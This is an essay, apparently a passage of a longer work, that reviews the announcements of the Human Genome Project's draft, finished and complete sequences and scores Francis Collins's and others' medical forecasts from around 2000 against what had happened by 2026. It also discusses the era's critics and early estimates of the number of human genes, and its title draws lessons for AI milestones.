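# Forecasts of Medical Benefit From the Human Genome, and Their Lessons for AI Milestones

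## What was finished in 2000, 2003 and 2022

The human genome is the complete set of genetic instructions in a human cell. One copy is about three billion chemical letters of DNA long. In 1990 the Human Genome Project, an international programme funded by public and charitable money, set out to read those letters in order. Its leaders announced a draft in June 2000 and a finished sequence in April 2003. A different group published the first sequence without gaps in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022).

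The first of these announcements, at a White House ceremony on 26 June 2000, came with forecasts about medicine. President Bill Clinton spoke of curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes, and that morning one of the lead scientists gave dates for expected medical advances. Twenty-six years is long enough to check these forecasts. Checking them is also useful outside genetics, because AI developers now announce capability milestones (demonstrated technical achievements, such as a benchmark score or a solved problem) faster than anyone can see their effects.

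Any such check has to start with the public statements that the task was finished. There were several, and they covered different things.

### DNA, genes and variants

DNA consists of two long strands wound around each other. Each strand is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Geneticists measure the length of DNA in these base pairs. A human cell carries its DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father.

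A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies. Most of the genes relevant here are recipes for proteins, which carry oxygen, digest food, pass signals between cells and do most of the body's other work. Every three letters of the recipe specify one link in the protein's chain, so changing a single letter can alter the protein or stop it from working. Xie Xiaoliang, who directs the Changping Laboratory in Beijing, put these recipes at only 2 percent of the genome in an anniversary essay, People's Daily's *人类基因组序列草图发表25年 这本生命“天书”有什么奥妙* (2026).

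Any two people have the same letter at more than 99 percent of positions in the genome. A place where people differ is called a variant. Many variants have no known effect, others slightly change the risk of a disease, and a few are enough to cause one. For example, a child who inherits two faulty copies of a particular gene has cystic fibrosis.

The order of the letters in a genome does not show where a gene begins, what its protein does, or which of a patient's millions of variants caused an illness. The scientists said so at the time. At a press briefing after the ceremony, Craig Venter, president of Celera Genomics, called a single genome "not all that useful" until researchers could compare it with those of the mouse, the dog and the chimpanzee (White House, 2000). Francis Collins, who led the public project, agreed.

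The sequence did speed up the search for genes, which is the first of many steps toward medical benefit. Collins had spent about ten years in the 1980s, with perhaps 100 other investigators, tracking down the cystic fibrosis gene. He told the reporters that, with the new database, one junior researcher could do it in a couple of weeks.

### From a gene to a medicine

In *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, Clinton (2000) described three steps from sequence to treatment. The first two were to identify every gene and to discover what the genes and their proteins do. The third, which requires most of the work, was to "rapidly convert that knowledge into treatments".

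Drug development begins with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on. Researchers need evidence that the target helps to drive the disease and that blocking or boosting it would help patients. They then look for a candidate molecule that acts on the target, and modify the candidate until it is strong enough, reaches the right tissue and does no serious harm in cells and animals.

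Trials in people follow. Phase 1 tests the candidate in a few dozen volunteers, mainly to establish a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in tens or hundreds of patients and gives early evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results hold up, a regulator may approve the drug. Even then, it reaches routine use only when doctors prescribe it and someone pays for it. The whole sequence commonly takes more than ten years, and most candidates that enter human trials fail.

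The translation lag, the time between a discovery and its routine use, is therefore long for drugs even when nothing goes wrong. A genome sequence mainly helps researchers choose a target, though it can also help them pick suitable patients for a trial. It does not shorten phase 3 for a disease that takes years to progress. A laboratory that knows which variant causes a disease can test patients for that variant without first developing a drug, so there was reason to expect tests before treatments.

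### The draft and its date

No sequencing technology, then or now, can read a whole chromosome at once. Machines read short fragments, and a computer joins them where their ends overlap. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, compare this to a jigsaw puzzle in which repetitive DNA is the blue sky, because a fragment of it fits equally well in many places.

The public project cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, mapped each to its place on the chromosomes, and then broke up and reassembled the pieces one at a time. Celera, which the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer launched in 1998 with Venter as its head, skipped the mapping. It broke up the whole genome at once and used a supercomputer to reassemble it. It also planned to charge for access to the result, while the public centres put their data online every 24 hours.

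Celera's arrival changed the public project's first goal. In February 1999 the heads of its five largest centres met in Houston to consider producing a "working draft" of the entire genome in little more than a year. Bob Waterston, who ran the centre in St. Louis, had doubts. The existing method had already produced about 15 percent of the sequence in finished form and could reach half by the end of 2000. But Sulston (2002), who headed the Sanger Centre in England, recalls in *Playing Politics*, a chapter of his memoir, that he argued for the draft because biologists could use rough sequence straight away and publishing it would prevent the sequence itself from being patented. There was also a political reason, since Collins expected Celera to declare the genome complete within little more than a year and Congress was under pressure to shut down the public effort.

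The draft sequence, which covered most of the DNA but still had gaps and errors, became a milestone in its own right. The target was about 90 percent of the genome by the spring of 2000. The Independent reported that the genome would have scientific value at that level.

On 29 March, the Human Genome Project's *Human Genome Sequence 2/3 Complete* (2000) reported that two billion of the three billion letters were in the public database. On 6 April, Celera announced that it had finished sequencing a human genome, though it had yet to put the fragments together. A day or two later, Collins told a meeting in Vancouver not to believe any group that claimed a finished genome in the next two years. According to Sulston, Celera's shares plunged and Collins's department issued a partial retraction. By 8 May, the public consortium's figure was 85 percent, according to the Sanger Institute's *Public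 consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000).

Clinton had tired of the quarrel by then and sent the White House science adviser a note that began "Fix it". Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy invited Collins and Venter to his house for beer and pizza on 7 May, and after three more meetings they agreed on a tie, with a joint announcement followed by simultaneous publication. According to Sulston, the two governments picked 26 June because Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, both happened to be free that day.

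Collins gave the consortium about a month's notice. David Haussler's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was helping to assemble the public sequence, which was still a "pile of DNA", as Haussler recalled in Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project's legacy is still yielding new advances*. There were 400,000 fragments, according to the Human Genome Project archive. Jim Kent, a graduate student, wrote the assembly program in four weeks, icing his wrists so he could keep typing. It had 10,000 lines of code according to UC Santa Cruz (2015), or 20,000 according to Tech Brew. The program produced its first assembled draft on 22 June, four days before the ceremony, and Celera finished its own assembly three days after Kent. Kent's draft was not available to the public until 7 July.

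The consortium's own press release, NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), made clear how much work remained. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, which Collins directed.) Mapped fragments covered 97 percent of the genome. The consortium had assembled sequence for about 85 percent, the same figure as seven weeks earlier, and 24 percent was in finished form. Three accounts of the assembled share differed, though all were below 90 percent. NHGRI gave it as 85 percent of the genome, while Collins at the ceremony gave it as 85 percent of the mapped 97 percent, or about 82 percent of the genome. Walgate's *Public or private?* reported a figure of 87 percent from the London press conference.

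A television reporter in London asked why they had not waited until they had finished. The director of the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for the British share, replied that they had always promised a draft by 2000. Sulston later said, more harshly, that both sides had stretched their definitions to fit the date and "were just a bunch of phonies". He was a fierce critic of Celera, so his judgements of the company need some discounting. But this one also criticises his own side, and the published percentages support it.

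### What the speakers promised

Clinton made the largest claims. He said genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most or all human diseases, and that in coming years doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". He also said it was now conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. As evidence he mentioned new drugs, already in clinical trials, that targeted faulty genes in some leukaemias and breast cancers. Drugs already in trials in June 2000 must have come from earlier work on particular genes, so they showed that the general approach could succeed but gave little evidence of what a whole genome would add.

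Speaking by video link, Blair ranked the moment above the discovery of antibiotics. Venter said there was "at least the potential to reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero" within the lifetimes of those present. Cancer was then killing about 2,000 Americans a day.

The same people qualified these statements, some of them within a sentence or two. Clinton called the achievement "only a starting point" and said that much hard work lay ahead. Venter described zero only as a potential, which depended on continued public spending on basic science and on companies turning discoveries into drugs. Collins was the most restrained speaker in the White House (2000) transcript of the ceremony. The day before, he had attended the funeral of his sister-in-law, who had died of breast cancer too early for genome research to help her. He said the day of the ceremony was perhaps "the end of the beginning".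 He gave his dated forecasts at the briefing afterwards, predicting tests of genetic risk in ten years and a transformation of treatment in 15 to 20.

At that briefing a reporter asked when Clinton's big breakthroughs might arrive. Venter hoped for the first within a few years but would not name a disease. He warned that the ones people cared about most could take longer, because researchers would have to learn how tens of thousands of genes work together. He said it would take most of the century to work out what all the genes and the rest of the sequence meant.

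The full transcripts of both events give a fairly sober picture, but the speakers' caveats were mostly about effort, money and time. Venter's remark about genes working together came closest to a doubt about the biology itself. Nobody at either event raised the possibility that knowing the genes might explain only a modest part of who gets a common disease.

### The later completion claims

| Date | What the scientists announced | What it covered | What it left out |
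|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Working draft (NHGRI) | Map of 97 percent, sequence for about 85 percent | Gaps throughout; 24 percent in finished form |
| February 2001 | Papers on the public and Celera drafts (Taylor and colleagues) | About 90 percent | The rest, and much of the ordering |
| April 2003; paper in 2004 | Finished sequence (Taylor and colleagues) | 99 percent of the euchromatin, at 99.99 percent accuracy | 341 gaps, and nearly all the heterochromatin |
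| March 2022 | Telomere-to-telomere genome (Nurk and colleagues) | 3.055 billion base pairs, every chromosome but Y | The Y chromosome |
| 2023 | Y chromosome from a second donor (Taylor and colleagues) | All the human chromosomes | Differences between people |

The papers of February 2001 were the first full account that outsiders could check. The public consortium published in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Sulston (2002) treats the papers as more important than the ceremony in *In the Open*, the next chapter of the memoir, because each team had to state in print how far short of complete its sequence was. Readers had needed that information, since an *Editorial* (2000) in a genomics journal had admitted that it was hard to understand what a "draft" represented.

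The "99 percent" of 2003 refers only to euchromatin, the part of the genome that holds nearly all the known genes. The rest, heterochromatin, is tightly packed and highly repetitive, and includes the centromeres, where each chromosome narrows. NHGRI estimated in 2000 that heterochromatin made up about 10 percent of the genome. It excluded heterochromatin from the project's aim, partly because it encodes little and partly because the bacteria used to copy DNA fragments could not carry it. The finished sequence had 2.85 billion letters, roughly 93 percent of the 3.055 billion in the complete 2022 sequence.

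The euchromatin also had gaps. A 2004 catalogue, *Integrative Annotation of 21,037 Human Genes Validated by Full-Length cDNA Clones*, searched the genome sequence of the time for gene copies that researchers had isolated from human cells. About 4 percent had no proper match, but most of those did match the mouse genome, which suggests that the genes were real and missing from the human sequence.

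Progress on the gaps was slow after that. The first end-to-end sequence of a human chromosome came sixteen years later, in *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome*. Longer reads made it possible. Nurk and colleagues combined a technology that reads about 20,000 letters at a time with very few errors and a less accurate one that reads more than 100,000, enough to span most repeats. They also chose an unusual cell line, from a failed pregnancy in which both sets of chromosomes came from the father and were almost identical, so that they would not have to separate two different versions of the genome.

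The team's main figure is the missing 8 percent that the new genome supplied. This 8 percent is the 238 million letters they added or corrected, including 182 million, or 6 percent of the genome, with no counterpart in the old reference. The team could not establish the order of the copies in three of five long arrays of near-identical genes, and advised readers to treat those three stretches as models.

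The missing DNA probably explains only a small part of why medical benefits were slow to arrive. Of the 182 million new letters, 92.4 percent are repeats, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, and only 99 of the 1,956 genes that Nurk and colleagues newly predicted appear to code for proteins. However, Taylor and colleagues report that errors in the old reference hindered the search for variants in hundreds of protein-coding genes, many of them medically relevant.

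Since 2023 the aim has shifted from one genome to many, a project with no natural end point. A pangenome is a reference that combines the genomes of multiple people, so that researchers do not overlook DNA that the single reference lacks. The first draft, in 2023, added 119 million letters of euchromatin that vary between people. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* reports that in 2025 Logsdon and colleagues sequenced 65 people of diverse ancestry. They assembled both sets of chromosomes for each person, and 39 percent of the chromosomes were complete from end to end.

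### A goal set in data

The Human Genome Project could finish because its goals were quantities of data. Ganguly (2020), in *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event*, describes its signature goal as generating the sequence of three billion letters. The intermediate targets also specified quantities, such as a percentage covered, an error rate and a count of variants. The consortium had planned to find 100,000 single-letter variants by 2003 and already had more than 300,000 in June 2000. Collins truthfully said at the ceremony that the project had met every milestone on schedule or early. In the same speech, he called advances in medicine "the real reason for doing this work", but no milestone measured those advances.

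Setting goals this way made sense because a sequencing centre can count its output, so funders could see what they were paying for. The five largest centres reported their counts on a conference call every Friday and forecast their output for the weeks ahead, but nobody could have drawn up a comparable schedule for curing diabetes.

Data goals can also be adjusted. In June 2000 NHGRI defined the final product as a sequence with no gaps and 99.99 percent accuracy, and expected it well before its 2003 target. The consortium declared the work complete in 2003, when the sequence met the accuracy standard but still had gaps.

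One of the next "horizons" Clinton listed was a virtually error-free sequence before April 2003, the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure. The consortium delivered something close to it that month. Another was to learn the function of every gene and turn the knowledge into treatments. Clinton gave no date for this goal and no way to tell when it had been met.

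## Forecasts made around 2000, scored

Francis Collins, unlike Clinton, dated his predictions. Between 1999 and 2001 he predicted what medicine would be like in 2010, 2020 and 2030 in a lecture to doctors, a paper in a leading medical journal, a set of slides and several talks. He often made two or three versions of the same prediction, some stronger than others, so the score depends on which version one reads.

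### John's visit to the doctor

In May 1999 Collins gave the Shattuck Lecture, an annual address to the Massachusetts Medical Society. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed it that July as *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999). In it, Collins described an imaginary patient in 2010 to show what gene-based medicine would mean in an ordinary practice.

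John is a 23-year-old college graduate who has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. A medical examination for a job found that he has high cholesterol (255 milligrams per decilitre). Heart attacks are common on his father's side of the family, and his father died at 48. The doctor offers him genetic tests. John agrees to 15, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, and declines 10 for illnesses with no proven prevention. He gives a cheek swab and gets the results in a week.

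His chances of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease are less than half the average. But his risk of coronary artery disease is 2.5 times the average, which gives him a 70 percent chance of developing it in his lifetime. His risk of colon cancer is 4 times the average, a 23 percent lifetime chance, and his risk of lung cancer is 6 times the average, a 40 percent lifetime chance. Collins had to invent some of the genes behind these results and labelled them as hypothetical.

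John's doctor prescribes a drug regimen fitted to his genes, which brings his cholesterol and heart risk down to normal. He will have a colonoscopy every year from age 45. Because of the lung cancer result, he joins a support group for smokers at high genetic risk, and he gives up smoking.

Parts of this story existed by 2010. Companies were selling genetic risk tests directly to the public. Collins had taken one, and in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) he called his results "rather riveting, despite the limited clinical validity and utility" of many of the predictions. But the medical core of the story was missing. Joyner and Paneth (2019), a physician at the Mayo Clinic and an epidemiologist at Michigan State University, reported that nobody since 1999 had discovered a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. They also cited a meta-analysis of 18 studies that did not support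 the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risks. Smoking itself raises the risk of lung cancer 20 to 100 times, depending on the type of tumour, and John evidently smoked despite that risk.

He also did not need most of the tests. His cholesterol and his father's early death already showed that he was at risk of heart disease. If a real doctor had prescribed a drug for it in 2010, it would most likely have been a statin, chosen without checking his genes. Since 2021, official US guidelines have advised everyone to start colon cancer screening at 45.

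Earlier in the same lecture, Collins had given good reasons for doubt. One of his examples was haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. It looked ideal for screening because it affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, one small change in one gene accounts for most cases, and doctors can treat it by regularly drawing blood. But the gene's penetrance (the share of people carrying a variant who develop the associated condition) was too low for doctors to predict from a positive test whether a patient would develop organ damage or have no symptoms. Collins concluded that population testing needed more research first. He also called the genetics of common diseases "a formidable task", and noted under a diagram of the route from gene to treatment that new therapies would generally take many more years. A few pages later, he gave John precise figures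 for five common diseases, all with more complex genetics than haemochromatosis.

### The same forecast in several strengths

Collins and McKusick (2001) published *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2001, the month the draft sequences appeared in print. Victor McKusick, of Johns Hopkins University, was one of the founders of medical genetics. The paper forecast that the prediction of disease risk and of drug response would "reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so", with designer drugs soon after.

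The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, published an adapted version by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. They forecast that in 2010 predictive tests would probably be "available for many common conditions". They thought it likely that by 2020 laboratories would take a molecular fingerprint of every tumour and doctors would choose the therapy to match. Collins went further at a meeting covered by Harvard Magazine (2001), predicting that by 2010 "we'll understand the genetic basis of most diseases".

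He was more careful on his slides, where he forecast only that predictive tests would be available for a dozen conditions by 2010. He reprinted his list for 2010 in *Nature* in April of that year, and in June he showed it to a conference of science writers, together with lists for 2020 and 2030 (Collins 2010, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*). The later lists are bolder. The one for 2030 includes an average life span of 90, a figure he had also given at a conference in Lyon, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*. Collins also expected major anti-technology movements by 2030, and a serious debate about whether humans should take charge of their own evolution.

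In *The Human Genome Project and Beyond*, a 2001 talk to teachers, Collins introduced his predictions by saying "they're probably wrong, but you know, what the heck". A minute later he said that checking a patient's genes before writing a prescription would "undoubtedly be standard-of-care for several drugs by 2010". The biotechnology magazine GEN has collected other forecasts he made around that time, including one that sequencing a genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030.

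Others in the project were less careful than Collins. The Human Genome Project's archive includes a prediction that the number of drugs on the market would grow at least sixfold by 2020, from "500 or so drugs in 2000". That would have required about 125 new drugs a year. The most that the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved in any year of that period was 59, in 2018.

### The scores

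The table scores each of Collins's forecasts as he worded it, against the date he gave. A forecast counts as missed if what it predicted arrived late, and as too cautious if it arrived years early. The first six rows are the list from *Nature*. The others come from the talk to teachers, the *JAMA* paper, the White House briefing of June 2000, the slides for 2020 and 2030, and the collection in GEN.

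| Forecast | Due | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests available for a dozen conditions | 2010 | On sale by 2010 for more than a dozen, though many were weak predictors | Met |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Colonoscopy or preventive surgery for carriers of high-risk cancer genes | Met |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Testing has spread, but many doctors are unsure how to read the results | Partly met |
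| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, its limits fiercely debated | 2010 | Fertility clinics in many countries offer it, and the debate goes on | Met |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | A law of May 2008 covers health insurance and employment, but not life insurance | Met |
| Access to genetic medicine still unequal | 2010 | Still unequal | Met |
| Gene tests standard before prescribing several drugs | 2010 | Routine for only a few drugs by then | Partly met |
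| Gene therapy successful for a few conditions | 2010 | First US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 | Missed |
| Genetic prediction of disease risk in the medical mainstream | About 2011 | Mainly for people with a strong family history | Missed |
| A complete transformation in therapeutic medicine | 2015 to 2020 | Large changes in some cancers and some rare diseases | Missed |
| Gene-based designer drugs for diabetes, hypertension and so on | 2020 | Genetics led to new cholesterol drugs, but to little for the two diseases named | Partly met |
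| Cancer therapy precisely targeted to the tumour's molecular fingerprint | 2020 | Standard in several cancers, but many patients have no matching drug | Partly met |
| Gene tests standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Testing before prescription is still uncommon | Missed |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Psychiatrists still diagnose from symptoms | Missed |
| Signs that altering inherited DNA could be safe | 2020 | Gene editing replaced the method he named, but nobody has shown it to be safe in embryos | Missed |
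| A genome sequence for less than $1,000 | 2030 | The sequencing company Illumina claimed it in 2014 | Too cautious |
| Gene therapy and gene-based drugs for many diseases | 2030 | A growing number of approvals, mostly for rare diseases | Not yet due |
| Genomics-based health care the norm | 2030 | Not the norm in any country | Not yet due |
| Average life span of 90 | 2030 | About 79 in the United States | Not yet due |
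| Gene therapies and gene-based drugs for most diseases | 2040 | Far from most | Not yet due |

All five of Collins's forecasts that plainly came true are on the list from *Nature*. Three are about services that would be offered, one is about a law, and one is a warning about inequality. None required a patient's health to improve. The forecasts that failed were about what doctors would routinely do or how well it would work.

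Some of the verdicts are debatable. The forecast of designer drugs is scored "partly" only because it included the words "and so on". The item on mental illness also included new therapies "under study" and shifting views in society, which were almost certain to come true. The forecast life span of 90 is not due until 2030, but a gain of eleven years in the next four looks unattainable.

### Three reckonings

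Collins was the first to score his own predictions, in a *Nature* essay of April 2010. He wrote that it was fair to say all six had come true, "with some caveats". He also called the consequences for clinical medicine so far "modest", and conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Both judgements can be true, because a test is available once a laboratory offers it, whether or not doctors have any use for it.

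He described the list as verbatim, but there was more than one version of it. On the slides he showed two months later, the item about discrimination is harder to meet because it requires "reasonably effective" federal solutions to both genetic discrimination and privacy. Neither version includes the forecast about prescriptions that he gave the teachers. The differences are small, and there is no sign that he chose the easier list on purpose. But a forecaster who has made the same prediction in several forms can nearly always find one that came true.

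Collins also cited the cost of sequencing, which had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. He said his own hunt for the cystic fibrosis gene, which had cost an estimated $50 million, would now take a few days. He added that doctors had powerful new drugs for some cancers and could accurately predict patients' response to more than a dozen drugs. He explained the slow start in medicine by what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. That may well be true, but the law sets no date by which the long-term effects must appear, so it can be used to excuse any forecast that is running late.

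He also made new predictions. He expected the $1,000 genome in three to five years, and Illumina announced it in four. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. For common diseases, the known variants accounted for only a small part of it, and he thought much of this "missing heritability" would probably be found. One possible source was rarer variants with larger effects, but a large British search, reported in 2015, found no evidence of them (Sturdy 2025, *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*).

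Meanwhile, Collins pushed back his date for the transformation. In June 2000 he put it 15 to 20 years away. Ten years later he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "ahead in the next 10 to 20 years" (*Human genome turns 10*, 2010). In *A genome story*, an anniversary commentary, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes".

Others were blunter that year. Nicholas Wade reported in *The New York Times* that the project's main medical goal, to find the genetic roots of common diseases and then treat them, remained largely elusive. Harold Varmus, a former director of the NIH, counted only a handful of major changes in routine medical practice. In an article about Collins, the NIH (2018) itself acknowledged that many of the promises "remain unrealized", though it added that patients were already benefiting in numerous ways.

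Joyner and Paneth chose a much harder test than the slides. The diagram from the Shattuck Lecture traces the routes from a disease gene to tests, prevention, drug matching, gene therapy and new drugs. Joyner and Paneth checked each part of it against the evidence of the next 19 years and judged that, apart from some niche uses, the evidence supported none of the assumptions behind it. They argue that genetic variants often predict common diseases less well than family history, neighbourhood, or simple measurements of body size and weight. They found that the genome project had had no impact on life expectancy "or any other public health measure".

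Their case against John is hard to answer, but some of their other standards are stricter than anything Collins promised for 2010. He had said that therapies would take many more years, and his only forecast about life span is for 2030. They also discount PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of cholesterol drugs, because the clue came from rare families and not from large population studies. But Collins recommended studying rare families for this purpose in the lecture, citing Parkinson's disease as an example. In January 2019 they dismissed the new cystic fibrosis drugs as costly and of modest effect, nine months before American regulators approved a much more effective combination.

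The magazine GEN reached the opposite verdict in 2021, when it asked experts about one forecast each to mark the 20th anniversary of the draft papers. The article concludes that Collins's predictions "have been fairly accurate overall". Its strongest evidence is his forecast of the cost of sequencing, which was much too cautious. On cancer, the oncologist Jesse Salk thought him "more on the mark than he probably realized", and listed tumour markers that doctors routinely use to choose drugs for breast, lung and colon cancers.

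Salk also runs a sequencing company, however, and so does the expert who judged the forecast on cost. The head of a gene therapy company judged gene therapy, and the co-founder of a business that sells supplements against ageing judged the forecast on ageing. The two experts the magazine introduces without naming a company gave the lowest marks. Laura Hercher, a genetic counselling researcher at Sarah Lawrence College, said that doctors' genetic education was "well short of the goal". The national coalition that Collins had counted on to teach them closed in 2013 for lack of money. Some women with a BRCA variant of unknown significance were having both breasts removed, which suggested that their surgeons had overestimated the danger. Mary Relling, of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said that testing patients' genes before prescribing "remains relatively rare". The magazine counted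 this forecast as partly true, but "missed" is fairer, because such testing was due to be standard practice for many drugs by 2020.

### The doubters of 2000

Forecasts like John's story were not new. Wulfsberg (2000), in *Medicine and Society*, a commentary for family doctors, cited a 1988 prediction by the director of the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion that most people would have genetic profiles by 2000, and that knowing their own risks would move them to change their lifestyles far more than general warnings did. Nothing of the kind had happened in primary care. In June 2000 the British geneticist Steve Jones wrote a report for policymakers, *Genetics in Medicine: Real Promises, Unreal Expectations* (Jones 2000), which included a section headed "DNA Is Simple, But Illness Is Complicated".

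The best-known objection appeared on 13 July 2000, less than three weeks after the White House ceremony, in the journal that had printed the Shattuck Lecture. In it, Neil Holtzman, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins who had chaired a federal task force on genetic testing, and the British psychologist Theresa Marteau largely rejected the idea that genetics would revolutionise medicine.

They first argued that penetrance is incomplete. Many people who carry a risk variant for a common disease never develop it, so a positive test predicts little about any one person. They also argued that each variant explains few of the cases in a population. For example, harmful variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, perhaps the strongest inherited risk factors for breast cancer, are carried by about 1 healthy woman in 400 and cause only about 5 percent of breast cancers. A test could therefore be very useful to carriers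 without helping in the other 95 percent of cases. Finally, they saw little scope for fitting treatment or prevention to a patient's genes.

Holtzman and Marteau expected many more tests for single-gene diseases, but thought safe and effective treatments would come much later. They thought genes that affect drug response were worth finding. They recommended testing the relatives of patients who were already ill instead of screening whole populations. They worried that the rush to genetics would draw attention away from social conditions, lifestyle and environment, which they thought accounted for a far larger share of common disease than genes did. Five months earlier, in *Genetic Testing*, Holtzman had told family doctors that understanding their patients' social environment was more likely to improve health than the drugs they prescribed.

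Some readers made a reasonable reply on the optimists' side in the journal's letters pages. Penetrance is low partly because other genes and the environment also affect whether a carrier becomes ill. Once researchers had identified those factors, they could pick out the carriers in real danger, and the same test would predict much more. This argument assumed that the missing factors would be few enough, and have large enough effects, to find and measure.

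Weiss and Terwilliger (2000), in *How many diseases does it take to map a gene with SNPs?*, bet against it. (SNPs are single-letter variants, and researchers were about to use maps of them to search for disease genes.) Terwilliger later put the argument in the form of an equation. A study compares markers, which are variants at known places in the genome, between people with and without a disease. The chance of finding a given marker in a patient is

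P(marker | disease) = Σ P(marker | causal variant) × P(causal variant | disease),

where the sum runs over the possible forms of the causal variant. The first factor on the right measures how reliably the marker travels with the variant that matters. Better maps and cheaper sequencing can push it close to certainty. The second factor measures how strongly having the disease points to that variant. It depends on biology and on how researchers choose their patients, and no map can improve it. If hundreds of variants each contribute a little, it will be weak however good the technology becomes.

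Terwilliger and other colleagues also simulated searches with 30,000 markers and up to 500 patients. The top-ranked marker nearly always appeared to have a larger effect than it did, because searching so many markers favors those whose apparent effects are inflated by chance. This overestimate began to shrink only when the true variant at least doubled the risk of disease, and they did not expect most variants in common diseases to have effects that large.

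The doubters are scored here by the rules applied to Collins, but none of them gave dates, which makes their forecasts harder to prove wrong. Holtzman and Marteau have been right so far about the prediction of common diseases. Sturdy reports that the dominant view in 2025 was still that scores combining many variants have low medical value. Penetrance has also turned out to be a larger problem than the optimists expected. Joyner and Paneth note that estimates of it fall as laboratories test more healthy people, and Gelb (2025) argued in a presidential address to the American Society of Human Genetics that the old idea of penetrance had "taken on new urgency". Holtzman and Marteau were also right that treatments for single-gene diseases would lag behind tests.

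They were too pessimistic about matching treatment to genes, at least in cancer, where the useful variants often arise in the tumour rather than being inherited. They were hopeful about genes and drug response, but that has been one of the slower areas to reach ordinary practice.

Weiss and Terwilliger were right about the biology. In 2007, a consortium of more than 50 British research groups published the first large study to compare the genomes of unrelated patients with those of healthy people. It warned that the variants it had found had modest effects, and that even these estimates were probably inflated. The doubters were wrong about the method, though. Terwilliger had called the value of the new maps dubious at best unless common variants turned out to have large effects, and he considered studies of families more powerful than studies of unrelated people. But the British study found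 24 regions of the genome linked to common diseases. Studies of the same design have since helped drug companies find new targets, which does not require a variant to predict anything about a single patient.

### Why the hopeful version prevailed

The objections appeared in prominent journals within weeks of the ceremony. They had little effect on policy, and one likely reason is money. Sturdy, who studied the British case from the 1990s onward, writes that "a promise is not just a prediction; it is a commitment". In his account, the hopes behind these promises were sincere, but the promises also brought people together around a plan and steered funds toward it, which a sober estimate could not have done. Eric Green, who succeeded Collins at NHGRI, came close to agreeing when he told GEN that bold predictions serve as inspiration and as a roadmap. Holtzman and Marteau, by contrast, asked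 for attention to poverty and lifestyle and had no comparable project to offer.

The British promises also changed when the results disappointed. At first the government backed research into common diseases, including UK Biobank, which collects genetic and medical data from volunteers. When the variants proved weak, officials turned to rare diseases and cancer, and in December 2012 they announced a project to sequence 100,000 genomes, with an initial £100 million. Talk of common diseases largely disappeared from the publicity. A second promise, that genomics would bring economic growth, did not depend on patients getting better at all, and Sturdy considers it instrumental in shaping the field. In the United States, too, both investment and "far-reaching claims" had accelerated twenty years on, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?*

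The press is also often blamed for exaggeration. In 2004, Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield tested this with 627 newspaper articles from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, which covered 111 scientific papers. Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype* reports that only 11 percent of the articles made moderately or highly exaggerated claims, 26 percent exaggerated slightly, and 63 percent did not exaggerate. Most contained no significant scientific error. Caulfield said the result surprised him.

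However, 85 percent of the articles covered only the benefits of the research. In a later essay, Caulfield emphasized this consistent playing down of risks and limitations. Journalists mostly passed on what the papers claimed but left out the drawbacks, so a newspaper reader could follow genetics for years without coming across the arguments about penetrance. Caulfield also cites a 2015 study of news stories about matching drugs to genes, which found that most overstated the benefits.

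## How many genes there are and what the rest of the DNA does

Researchers could soon check one forecast from around 2000, the number of human genes, against the sequence. In the Shattuck Lecture, Collins put it at "80,000 or so", repeating a common estimate of the time. The 50th release of GENCODE (2026), an international catalogue of genes, came out in June and lists 19,442 human genes that code for proteins. The earlier estimate was about four times too high.

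### The rival estimates

The best-known estimate of the number of human genes was 100,000. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, reached it in the mid-1980s by dividing the three billion letters of the genome by the length of a typical gene, about 30,000 letters. He meant it as a rough guide, but textbooks adopted it. In 1992 the director of the NIH told Congress that there were "well over 100,000 genes", according to *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, a history Ledbetter and Utz wrote for NHGRI.

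Gilbert assumed in his calculation that genes fill the whole genome. Dunham (2000), in *The Gene Guessing Game*, corrected the estimate using data from chromosomes 21 and 22, the first two the public project finished. Genes took up only 32.4 percent of their sequence, which lowers the estimate from 100,000 to about 35,000 genes.

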